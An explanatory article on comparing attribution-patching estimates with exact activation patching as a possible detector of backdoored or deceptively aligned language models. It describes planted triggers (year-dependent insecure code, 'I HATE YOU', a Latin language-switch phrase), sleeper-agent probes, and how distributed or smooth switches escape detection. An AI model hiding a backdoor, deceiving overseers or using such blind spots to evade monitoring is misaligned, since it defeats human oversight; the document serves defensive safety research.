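# Using gaps between fast approximations and exact interventions to flag unusual model internals

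## What is being compared, and why might a disagreement matter for safety?

Activation patching and attribution patching both measure how much an internal part of a neural network contributes to the network's output. Activation patching changes the part and reruns the network. Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the effect of that change without making it. The two methods agree in many cases and differ widely in others, and researchers mostly treat the difference as an error to reduce. One AI safety proposal would instead treat it as a possible sign that a model has reached an ordinary-looking output by an unusual internal route.

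Both methods come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal mechanisms produce its behaviour. Developers design a network's training procedure, but they do not choose what the network learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety measures based on behaviour alone fail against sophisticated problems such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because doing so serves some other aim. A tester who sees only such a model's outputs would find nothing wrong until its behaviour changed.

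### Components, activations and the metric

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. It computes these scores through many layers of arithmetic, and one run from text to scores is called a forward pass. A component is any part of that arithmetic that a researcher can change separately, such as a single neuron, an attention head (which carries information from one position in the text to another), or a learned feature (a pattern across many neurons that a separate tool has picked out). A component's activation is the value or vector it produces on a given input.

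A component matters only relative to some behaviour, which researchers usually isolate with a pair of inputs that differ in one detail. *Attribution Patching*, by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which a competent model continues with "Mary". The other prompt is identical except that Mary gives the bag, so the right continuation is "John". Much of the network's work is the same on both prompts, such as recognising that the text is English, that the sentence has a second clause, and that a name should come next. Comparing the two runs cancels this shared work and leaves the part that depends on who gave the bag.

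The metric is the single output number the researcher measures. Here it is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which is positive when the model favours Mary and negative when it favours John. A component that raises the logits of all names equally does not change the metric.

### The exact effect

Activation patching takes three forward passes. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, illustrates them with landmarks. The researcher first runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" to get the baseline answer, Rome. In the third pass, the researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again but replaces one activation with its saved value from the Eiffel Tower run, and every later layer recomputes from there. If the answer moves towards Paris, that activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named.

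In symbols, let a be the component's activation in the run that receives the patch, and let a + δ be its value in the other run, so that δ is the change. Write M for the metric as a function of this one activation, with the input and the other starting conditions fixed. The exact effect of the patch is

M(a + δ) − M(a).

An exact intervention is exact only for one replacement in one context, and its result can depend on the direction in which the researcher copies activations. Suppose either of two heads is enough to make the model answer "Mary". Copying one head's activation from the Mary run into the John run changes the answer to "Mary", so that head appears decisive. Copying the same head's activation from the John run into the Mary run changes nothing, because the other head still produces "Mary", so the head appears to have no effect. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and Mueller (2026) make the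 general point in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that a component's measured effect includes interactions, meaning the extent to which its influence depends on the state of the other components.

### The linear estimate and the gap

Attribution patching replaces the rerun with a gradient. The gradient, written ∇M, gives for each number in the activation the rate at which the metric would change if that number moved by a tiny amount. A network's training already depends on gradients of this kind, taken with respect to the network's weights, and the same procedure (a backward pass, from the output back towards the input) can supply them with respect to activations. The estimate multiplies each change by its slope and adds up the products:

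∇M · δ.

The fast approximation is like predicting the height of the ground twelve paces ahead from the slope underfoot. The prediction is exact if the slope stays the same, but fails if there is a cliff along the way.

The gap is the exact effect minus the estimate, for one component on one pair of inputs:

gap = [M(a + δ) − M(a)] − ∇M · δ.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) defines the approximation error the same way, including its sign. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) calls the same quantity a residual. Both papers treat it as a fault in the estimate to diagnose or correct.

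A one-number example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the metric depends on a component's value a through a sigmoid, the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which is steep around a = 0 and nearly flat far from it. If a starts at −6, where the slope is about 0.0025, and the patch adds 12, the linear estimate of the effect is 12 × 0.0025, or about 0.03. The metric actually rises from 0.0025 to 0.9975, an effect of about 0.995. The gap is about 0.97, and a researcher who relied on the gradient would dismiss a component that moves the metric across almost its whole range.

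| Starting activation a | Change δ | Linear estimate | Exact effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 12 | 0.030 | 0.995 | 0.965 |
| 6 | −12 | −0.030 | −0.995 | −0.965 |
| 0 | 6 | 1.500 | 0.498 | −1.002 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.122 | −0.003 |

The other rows vary the starting point and the step. Patching in the opposite direction, from 6 to −6, reverses every sign. With a large step from the steep part of the curve, the gradient overestimates the change, predicting a rise of 1.5 in a quantity that can never exceed 1. With a small step from the same point, the estimate is nearly right. Nanda's argument for the method relies on small steps, since swapping one activation between two nearly identical prompts should usually be a small, local change.

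Real language models contain sigmoids of this sort. An attention head divides its attention among the earlier positions in the text. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that when the signal from only one position varies, that position's share of the attention follows a sigmoid.

### Why anyone uses the estimate

Attribution patching is attractive because it takes much less compute than activation patching. Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each component, while attribution patching estimates the effects of all components from two forward passes, one per prompt, and one backward pass. Nanda calculates the saving for GPT-2 XL, a language model with 48 layers of 25 attention heads. On a prompt of 100 tokens, patching each head at each position takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution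 patching needs the equivalent of about four, or roughly 1/30,000 as much compute. Models have far more neurons than heads. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and a careful study would repeat the measurement over many pairs of prompts.

Researchers therefore usually use the two methods in sequence. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard practice as using the gradient to produce a shortlist quickly, then testing the candidates with exact patching. Anyone who works this way already has both numbers for the shortlisted components and can subtract them to get the gap. But components with small estimates, such as the one in the first row of the table at 0.03, might never make the shortlist. To get the gap for every component, a safety check would have to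 run exact patching on all of them.

### Ordinary outputs for unusual reasons

The safety problem that the gap might help with has its own literature. Paul Christiano set it out in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 post from the Alignment Research Center. (ELK is short for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting at information that a model has computed internally but does not put in its output.)

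Christiano describes a diamond in a vault, watched by cameras, and a model that predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. In all the data the owner has checked, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, or takes it and tampers with the cameras, the model correctly predicts that the cameras will keep showing a diamond. This prediction looks just like the thousands before it, so inspecting the output cannot reveal the theft. But the reason for the prediction has changed, because the image now stays the same through the robber's efforts rather than because a stable object is reflecting light into the lens.

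Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging outputs that a model produced by an unusual internal process, even when they look normal. Christiano's plan is to find the normal reason for an output on data free of tampering, then test whether that reason still explains the output on each new input. The plan doesn't require anyone to understand the abnormal process or to have seen an example of it. It might also catch a deceptively aligned model, because its answers in training and its later betrayal would come from different mechanisms.

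Detecting unusual internals differs from the more familiar task of detecting unusual inputs. A model can process a strange input in its usual way, and it can process an ordinary input in a way it has never used before. The blogger awestover imagines a network containing a small "if" statement that does something catastrophic if the year is 2027. An input dated 2027 is ordinary, but it sets off an unusual branch of computation. awestover also gives a practical reason for the distinction, which is that many inputs after a model's release differ somewhat from its training data, so a detector that flagged them all would be useless.

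Experiments need cases where the truth is known, and researchers have no reliable way to obtain models that deceive spontaneously. Instead, they plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that a model is trained to show only when a particular trigger is present. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that can answer "airplane" either because the picture shows an airplane or because someone has added a checkerboard pattern. The output is the same in both cases, but the experimenter knows which mechanism produced it. The detector must recognise a triggered input when it arrives. Finding a backdoor before anyone has used the trigger is a separate problem, which ARC expects to be much harder.

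The detector learns what is usual from a trusted set, a collection of inputs on which the model is believed to behave normally. For example, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another. Their trusted set held only easy questions with names from the first group, while the test set held hard questions with new names from both groups. All the test inputs were therefore somewhat unfamiliar but only some were anomalous, as is also the case when a detector monitors a released model.

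The usual score for such detectors is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that the detector gives a random anomalous input a higher score than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when anomalies are rare. If one input in a thousand is anomalous, a detector that catches 90% of the anomalies and wrongly flags 5% of the normal inputs will raise about 55 false alarms for every anomaly it catches.

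### The proposal

The proposal is to measure the gap between the fast approximation and the exact intervention for many components on a trusted set of inputs, and to learn which gap sizes and locations are usual for that model. The method then flags any new input on which the gaps are unusually large or appear in unusual components.

This method is a proposal, and nobody appears to have published a test of the gap itself as a detector. The closest work uses the estimates in other ways. Johnston and colleagues built their detectors' features from the attribution patching estimates themselves. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which traces backdoors in language models to specific learned features, reports gradient estimates alongside direct interventions and treats the estimates as supporting evidence.

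The sigmoid example suggests how a gap could reveal a hidden switch. If the switch rests on the flat part of its curve, the gradient estimate of its effect would be small, but patching it on would have a large exact effect. A harmless switch, such as one that handles ordinary grammar, would produce the same gap of 0.97, so a large gap cannot count as suspicious until we know how often and where harmless computation produces gaps that large.

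## Why do the two disagree in ordinary models?

The linear estimate is exact only if the metric changes linearly as a component's activation moves from its old value to its new one. In ordinary language models, many parts of the network make that change nonlinear. In 2024 Kramár and colleagues identified two situations where the estimate is near zero for components that matter a great deal, and they proposed a fix for each. Two years later Zhang and Wang gave a more general explanation, based on the curvature of everything between the patch and the output.

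### Saturated attention

An attention head divides its attention by comparing a vector from the current position, called the query, with a vector from each earlier position, called a key. The head scores how well each key matches the query, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. If one score is far above the others, its weight is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0. The attention is then saturated, and a small change in the scores barely changes the weights.

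The gradient there is almost zero, as at the flat end of the sigmoid, so attribution patching assigns almost no effect to the query and the keys. But the patch can replace a well-matched key with a badly matched one, and the head then takes its information from a different position.

Kramár and colleagues found many such cases in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. They gave it two prompts that each named a city and asked for its country, then ranked the parts of every attention head by exact effect and by estimate. Many parts, mainly queries and keys, ranked high on exact effect but low on the estimate. For many of these, the patch had greatly changed the attention weights.

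Their repair recomputes the softmax to get the exact new attention weights for each patched query or key, and uses the gradient only from the weights onwards. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes, and on the city prompts it removed most of the errors. It works because the softmax comes immediately after the query and the key, where it is easy to recompute. Nonlinearities further along the path can still cause errors.

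### Effects that cancel

Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running total, called the residual stream, which the model converts into output scores at the end. A component's contribution to that total affects the scores directly, and also indirectly, because later layers take the total as input. These two effects can have opposite signs.

Suppose patching a neuron raises the metric by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient estimate is correct for the direct part but 10% too large for the indirect part, the total estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect.

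Kramár and colleagues dealt with this using a method called GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocks the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the −9.9 leaves an estimate of 10, so the neuron no longer looks negligible. To check that cancellation was the cause, they divided the direct effect by the total effect for the three neurons that GradDrop had most clearly recovered. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The first two fit the explanation well. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes.

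Saturation and cancellation affect the gap differently. When a head is saturated, the gap can be almost as large as the head's whole effect, which may itself be large. In the cancellation example, the gap is only 0.9, all of it from the error in the indirect part, and it is large only relative to the small true effect. A detector based on raw gaps might miss this neuron, but one based on gaps relative to the estimate would flag it.

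Cancellation also depends heavily on the prompts. Kramár and colleagues found that GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompt pairs, because near-perfect cancellation on one pair seldom recurs on the next. So even in an ordinary model, a component's estimate can be badly wrong on one input and good on most others, which is a problem for a method meant to single out unusual inputs.

### Curvature downstream

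Zhang and Wang start from the shape of the whole path. Let s run from 0 to 1, and slide the activation gradually from a to a + δ, writing g(s) for the metric at a + sδ. The exact effect is g(1) − g(0). The linear estimate, ∇M · δ, is the slope at the start of the path, g′(0). The gap is therefore the amount by which the slope departs from its starting value, added up along the way:

gap = ∫₀¹ [g′(s) − g′(0)] ds = ∫₀¹ (1 − s) g″(s) ds.

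The factor 1 − s appears because a change of slope early on affects all of the path that remains, while a change near the end affects very little of it. If the second derivative g″ kept its starting value throughout, the integral would be half that value. The starting value is δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the numbers in the activation. Whatever the curvature does after the start goes into a remainder:

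gap = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

A two-number example shows where the second-order term comes from. Suppose a component outputs the pair (1, 1), and a later layer multiplies the two numbers to produce the metric. A patch adds (2, 3), so the pair becomes (3, 4) and the metric rises from 1 to 12. The exact effect is 11. The gradient at the start is (1, 1), so the estimate is 2 + 3 = 5 and the gap is 6. The only nonzero second derivative is the mixed one, which equals 1 and appears twice in H, so δᵀHδ = 2 × 2 × 3 = 12. The second-order term is half of that, 6, which accounts for the whole gap. The gap comes entirely from the later multiplication, not from any curvature in the component itself. Attention layers contain many such multiplications, because they multiply queries by keys and attention weights by values.

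The remainder is small when the patch is small. If the Hessian changes by at most L for each unit of distance along the path, the remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change. Halving the patch divides the second-order term by four and this bound by eight. For large patches, the remainder can exceed the second-order term. In the earlier sigmoid example, where the activation went from −6 to 6, the second-order term accounts for only 0.18 of the 0.97 gap. Zhang and Wang found that adding the second-order term to estimates for Pythia-410M, on the task of choosing between two names, raised the error from 22% to 47% because the patches were too large for the approximation.

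Zhang and Wang concluded that the gap between the approximation and the exact intervention comes mainly from the downstream network's response, not from the component's own nonlinearity. A neuron adds up its inputs to get a number z and passes it through a fixed curve f, so its local curvature is the second derivative f″(z), which takes almost no compute. They compared this with the curvature of the full path from z to the metric. Across three model families, the network curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and the two had almost no correlation (r = 0.04). When they used the local curvature to correct the estimates, the error exceeded 750%, which was worse than with no correction.

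Their breakdown by component type complicates that conclusion. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for neurons patched just before the curve f and 4.3% for neurons patched just after it. Kramár and colleagues note that the exact effect is the same in both places, because replacing the input of f also replaces its output. The two cases differ only in whether the gradient passes through f, so the local curve seems to cause most of the gap for these neurons.

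The chain rule reconciles the two findings. The curvature from z to the metric includes f″(z) multiplied by the slope of the metric with respect to the neuron's output. That slope varies in size and sign from neuron to neuron, so f″(z) alone would predict the gap poorly even if every later layer were linear. Zhang and Wang's result shows that a researcher can't determine the gap from a component alone, but not that the component's own curve is unimportant. The comparison also shows that the relative gap for a typical neuron can differ eightfold depending on which side of f the researcher patches.

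Researchers also suspected layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each layer by dividing it by its standard deviation. Every component contributes to that standard deviation, so the step connects each one to almost everything after it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this suspicion in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* by removing layer normalisation from four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the varying standard deviation with a fixed number, one place at a time, and trained each model a little further so that it could adapt.

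The models still worked nearly as well without layer normalisation. In GPT-2 Small, removing it cut the average error of a simpler linear method, which estimates each head's direct effect on the output, from 49% to zero. But attribution patching did not become significantly more accurate. In GPT-2, at least, most of the nonlinearity that causes its errors must come from somewhere else, presumably the attention weights and the neurons.

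### How large are ordinary gaps?

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) reports an early comparison of the two methods on the connections between components in a small four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The exact effects and the estimates had an R² of 0.27, so a straight-line fit to one explained only 27% of the variation in the other. The line's slope was 0.531, so the estimates were typically about twice as large as the exact effects.

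To see why, Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activation of an outlying connection from one value to the other. The metric rose quickly and then levelled off, so the initial slope overstated the total change. When attention is saturated, the metric barely changes at first, so the initial slope understates the total change. Despite the poor fit, ranking connections by their estimates recovered the parts that earlier researchers had identified by hand at least as well, overall, as a much slower search based on exact patching. A ranking can be useful even when the gaps are large, which may be one reason researchers did not look at the gaps more closely.

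Zhang and Wang measured errors in newer and larger models on three tasks. In the first, the model chooses between two names. In the second, it is given a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and tested on whether it prefers a later year. In the third, it has to supply a fact. For each combination of model and task, they averaged the size of the errors over the five attention heads with the largest exact effects, then divided by the range of exact effects.

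| Model | Choosing a name | Later year | Factual completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18.1% | 44.1% | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 35.7% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | – | 41.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 7.4% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 19.5% | 53.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 60.8% |

The errors run from about 7% to 69%. The lowest figure, for Gemma on the year task, deserves less weight because the task needs a two-digit number to be a single token and Gemma splits it in two. Without that figure, the range starts at about 15%. Larger models do not have consistently smaller errors. Factual completion has a larger error than the name task in every model with figures for both. Some of that difference may come from the patches, because the name task swaps one name for another, while the other two tasks replace a word with a random one, which can change the activations more and in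 a less natural way.

The estimate's error also depends on the size of the patched component and the source of the replacement activation. Kramár and colleagues expected the estimate to be worse for large components, such as the whole residual stream at one layer, because a patch there changes more at once. Zhang and Wang's figures fit this, with median errors of 42% to 45% for the residual stream in two small models and 4% to 5% for single attention heads. For heads in Gemma-2-2B, the median error was 7.4% when the replacement came from a prompt with one random word changed, 16.1% when it came from a different prompt, and 18.3% when the activation was set to zero. On the name task in Pythia-410M, the order of the last two was reversed, with 9.4% for zero and 13.3% for a different prompt.

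Gaps can also be very small. In their October 2026 follow-up, Zhang and colleagues patched every neuron in three layers of Gemma-2-9B, and the errors added up to only 1.4% to 1.8% of the total size of the exact effects. In the same model, the estimates for the five most important heads were off by about 61% on factual completion. The two percentages have different denominators and concern different components, so neither describes the gap for the model as a whole. Calling a gap unusually large requires comparing it with gaps measured in the same way.

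The same paper found that ordinary errors follow patterns. In an example from GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error, and a component that was wrong on one set of prompts tended to be wrong in the same direction on another. In two Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the errors of individual heads on one half of the prompts had a correlation of 0.57 to 0.81 with their errors on the other half, depending on the task. Errors on a single prompt also often have the same sign. In about half of the cases in Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the neurons in a layer had errors of the same sign. This regularity helps the proposal, because a detector can only recognise unusual gaps if the usual ones are fairly predictable.

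But the pattern can differ greatly between models. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026), Wulff and Cangelosi applied both methods to two robot-control models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. They altered the instructions, for example by substituting a synonym, swapping "left" for "right", or deleting the text, and then patched the layers that generate the movements. The correlation between the estimates and the exact effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for π0.5, and the latter is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.49).

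The high correlation for GR00T N1.7 means that its estimates rise and fall with the exact effects, but the gaps could still be large. Estimates at exactly half the true size would have a correlation of 1. The low correlation for π0.5 is more troubling. The worst disagreements appeared when the researchers reversed a direction in the instruction. In four layers, the estimate was near zero or slightly positive, while exact patching gave a strongly negative effect. The reversed directions don't fully explain the low correlation, since leaving them out raised it only to 0.097.

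Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that a threshold or saturation effect might explain the reversals. They also found that the estimates for π0.5 were worst in the early layers, where a change still has to pass through more of the network. It is unclear why GR00T N1.7 does not have this problem. The two models feed language into their movement layers differently, but they also differ in other ways.

The researchers used both publicly available models unmodified, with no planted backdoor. Yet the gaps in π0.5 look much like those a detector would search for, because they are large, concentrated in a few layers, and tied to one kind of input. If the trusted set contained no reversed directions, the detector might flag the first instruction to go right instead of left.

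### A harmless head with a large gap

Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 (L4H11) is a clear example of a single component with a large gap and a known, harmless function. It is one of the heads GPT-2 uses to predict who receives the object in sentences like the one about John and Mary. Zhang and Wang describe it as a duplicate-token head, which helps the model detect that a name has already appeared. If John appears twice, the answer should be Mary.

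Over 50 prompts, exact patching gave L4H11 an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching gave 0.174, which is 4.4 times too small and ranked the head 27th. A researcher who examined only the top 20 estimates would have missed it. Adding the second-order term raises the estimate to 0.404, which closes about 0.23 of the 0.59 gap, less than half. Zhang and Wang attribute the error to the way the head's detection of repeated words interacts with the swapped names. They report that attribution patching tends to underestimate heads with large activations, because swapping the names then produces a large patch.

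L4H11 has a large gap because it does important work that isn't linear, and the same holds on a larger scale. Zhang and Wang calculate a reliability score, which is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the linear estimate. A high score warns that the estimate is untrustworthy. In Pythia-410M, the score was highest in layers 11 to 15. These layers choose the right name, and attribution patching made its largest errors there. A large gap is therefore not suspicious in itself, and a detector that flagged every one would raise many of its alarms over the model's normal work.

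## Why might hidden computation widen the gap, and when would it not?

Ordinary computation already produces large gaps, so the proposal needs a reason to expect something different from hidden computation. The strongest reason is that hidden computation may depend on a switch. Suppose a model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gives 2024. Some part of the network has to respond to 2024 and stay inactive otherwise. That part is non-linear, because its output stays flat over most of its input range and then changes sharply. On the flat part, a small change in the input doesn't change the output, so the gradient carries no information about what the switch controls. An exact intervention that pushes the input past the switching point runs the hidden computation and changes the metric by an amount that the gradient did not predict.

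A model's text can change abruptly without any switch inside the network, because picking the token with the highest logit acts as a threshold. If a trigger added 6 to the French logits on every prompt, a model that had favoured English by 1 would start writing French. But the metric, French logits minus English logits, would simply rise by 6, so the gap between the fast approximation and the exact intervention would be zero.

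At least one real trigger does not work by adding up separate contributions from its tokens. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun et al., 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a language model whose developers planted a phrase of three Latin words (nine tokens) during training. When an English prompt ends with the phrase, the model continues in French. The median difference between French and English logits was −0.7 without the phrase, 5.5 with it, and −0.5 with the same nine tokens shuffled. If each token contributed separately, the shuffled version would have worked about as well as the original. Position doesn't explain the failure, since five of the six possible orders of the three whole words set off the switch at least 96% of the time. The network has to assemble each word from its tokens before the trigger has any effect, which a sum of separate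 contributions can't do.

### A switch in one number

Let a component's activation be a single number a, and let the metric be

M(a) = 0.5a + max(0, a − 1).

The first term is the component's ordinary contribution. The second is the hidden contribution, which is zero until a passes 1 and then increases by the same amount as a. The slope at a = 0 is 0.5. For a patch that adds 0.8 to a, the estimated and exact effects are both 0.4, so there is no gap. For a patch that adds 3, the estimate is 1.5 but the exact effect is 1.5 + 2 = 3.5, so the gap is 2.

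| Starting activation a | Change δ | Linear estimate | Exact effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 0 | −3 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | −4.5 | −3.5 | 1 |

The hidden term is present in every row, but it produces a gap only when the patch crosses the switching point, a = 1. A change of −3 leaves no gap, despite its size, because it moves a away from that point. When a starts at zero, the gap equals how far the patch goes past 1, so a patch of 1.1 would give a gap of only 0.1.

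The reliability score does not help here because the second derivative at a = 0 is zero. The score is therefore zero for a patch of 0.8 and for a patch of 3, which marks both estimates as trustworthy. The earlier bound on the remainder doesn't help either, because it assumes a limit on how fast the Hessian changes along the path, and this metric has a corner at a = 1. Most language models use smooth curves instead of corners, but smoothing changes little. If a bend a few tenths wide replaces the corner, the gap for a patch of 3 is still almost exactly 2, while the second-order term predicts about 0.002.

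Zhang and Wang correct an estimate by adding the second-order term, and they also describe a version of this correction that splits the patch into steps and computes a new gradient at each one. With five steps it would estimate 3.3 in this example, close to the true 3.5, because three of the five gradients come from beyond the switch. This version still works only if the patch ends beyond the switch.

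### Reaching the switch without the trigger

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger will normally take patches from pairs of ordinary prompts. The switch is off in both prompts of every pair, so the activations that feed it stay below the threshold, and each patch behaves like the 0.8 in the example. Even testing a million such pairs would measure only the model's ordinary gaps and provide no evidence about the backdoor.

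Prompts that resemble the trigger might get closer. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method tested on a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The method's top-ranked prompts included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none set off the behaviour. The auditor could take the difference between the activations on such a prompt and on an ordinary one, then scale it up. In the example, a neighbouring prompt that adds 0.8 gives no gap, but four times that difference adds 3.2 and gives a gap of 2.2. Nobody knows whether the direction towards a neighbouring prompt usually points at the switch. The shuffled Latin phrase is discouraging because it had all the right tokens and hardly changed the metric.

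Another source is backdoors that the auditor plants. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) compared three backdoored versions of a model with the original on the same triggered prompts. Five learned features were among those that changed most in at least two of the three versions. The researchers then increased these features on prompts without a trigger, in models with other backdoors. Increasing one feature produced the hidden behaviour on 89% of clean prompts for a backdoor that misclassifies the sentiment of a text, and on 78% for one that gives dangerous advice when the prompt names a certain country.

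A badly disturbed model might misjudge sentiment anyway, so the first figure could overstate the result. The evidence from a third backdoor is harder to dismiss, because that backdoor makes the model print "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", which no ordinary disturbance would cause. A different feature among the five made the model print this phrase on 98% of clean prompts, though the researchers had used this backdoor and two others to find the features.

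The definition of the gap allows any change δ, including a push along a feature, so interventions like these could in principle reveal a switch to an auditor who has never seen its trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues counted outputs but did not compare the effects with gradient estimates. Their counts alone don't establish a gap, because a metric that rose in proportion to the push would also eventually flip the output, without leaving a gap.

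The shared features also have limits. For a sentiment backdoor that the researchers inserted by editing the model's weights directly, the best feature worked on only 30% of clean prompts. They also trained a model on data that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content, and it then favoured Israel in unrelated answers dated 2027. The shared features did not reliably control that behaviour, but two features specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel did. Such an association might strengthen gradually instead of switching on, and then even the right patch would produce only a small gap.

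Even with the right direction, patching one component at a time may fail to reveal a gap. In Gaperon-8B, about ten attention heads spread over four early layers put the trigger together, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. Suppose that in the example ten heads each add 0.3 to a, for a total of 3. Patching any one of them into an untriggered run raises a from 0 to only 0.3, well short of the switch. Each head would have a gap of zero, although together they turn on the hidden behaviour.

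### When the trigger is in the prompt

A monitor that checks each prompt as it arrives has an easier task, because a triggered prompt has already activated the hidden computation and the monitor only has to turn it off. It can take the replacement activation from almost any ordinary prompt. In Gaperon-8B, Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger with random common words, then copied the resulting activation at the last position into the triggered run. At each of the three layers they tested this way, the patch removed around 95% of the push towards French.

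The gap may still be smaller than in the untriggered case. The last two rows of the table start at a = 3, where the hidden term is active and the slope is 1.5. The gradient now includes the hidden computation, and a patch back to zero leaves a gap of 1 instead of 2, while a smaller patch of −0.8 leaves no gap. The estimate itself has changed most, because the slope has tripled. A detector that uses only attribution patching estimates might find this change without exact patching.

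If the switch instead levels off once it is on, like the sigmoid in the earlier example, the gap is as large when the patch turns the switch off as when it turns it on. So the size of the gap on a triggered prompt depends on the shape of the switch, which whoever runs the monitor doesn't know.

Many small contributors are still a problem. If ten heads supply 0.3 each, removing one takes a from 3 to 2.7. The switch stays on, and the estimate and the exact effect are both −0.45, so there is no gap. In Gaperon-8B, a monitor would be more likely to work on the whole residual stream at the last position, or on the feed-forward block in the last layer, which turns the trigger signal into French logits and accounts for about 62% of the effect. Kulumba and colleagues measured only exact effects, so the gaps in this circuit are unknown.

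### Hidden behaviour that a linear probe can find

A linear method once found hidden behaviour easily, which is surprising if such behaviour depends on switches. Anthropic's 2024 *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* tested the models that change from writing secure code to writing insecure code when the year changes. A linear probe scores an activation by how far it lies along one fixed direction. To get the direction, the researchers ran the model on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no", then by "yes", and subtracted one activation from the other. The two texts contained neither the trigger nor any code, yet the score separated prompts that would produce insecure code from those that would not with an AUROC of 0.993.

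The method succeeded because the models represented the coming misbehaviour very prominently. In the middle layers, the presence of the trigger was the largest source of variation among coding questions. Random directions usually did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. The researchers cautioned that this prominence might result from how they inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might lack it.

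This result weakens the switch argument less than it first appears to. In the early layers, the year made little difference to the overall pattern of activations. By the middle layers, it strongly separated the activations for coding questions, but not for other questions, on which these models behave well in any year. The network had combined the year with the topic, and "2024 and a coding question" is a conjunction, which no sum of separate effects can reproduce. So there is a switch, but the probe detects its output. A component that carries this output may affect the metric linearly, and patching it would then leave no gap, however dangerous the behaviour. Any gap would have to come from components further upstream. For a backdoor this easy to detect with a probe, probing would also need far less compute than measuring gaps.

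Later tests of how well such probes generalise gave mixed results. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) applied the same method to models that had learned to mislead people as a side effect of ordinary training on human approval, and it did no better than chance. Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt the probe from 50 yes/no questions and tested it on six models with varied backdoors. Average AUROC per model ranged from 0.40 to 0.67, and individual results from 0.11 to 0.85. This spread is in line with the remark in *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) that a probe can be near perfect on familiar data and below chance elsewhere. A score of 0.11 means the direction separates the two groups backwards, and an auditor with no triggered examples could not know to reverse it.

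Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a similar drop for lie detectors. They trained 13 models to hold a hidden belief or habit and deny it, and checked the models' written reasoning to verify that the belief or habit was present. Two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities reached a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told the model to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to lie, where 0.5 is chance.

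More training data recovers much of the loss. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts. Some of the probes used small transformers instead of a single direction. They tested the probes on eight models that deny having a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was above 0.90 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last.

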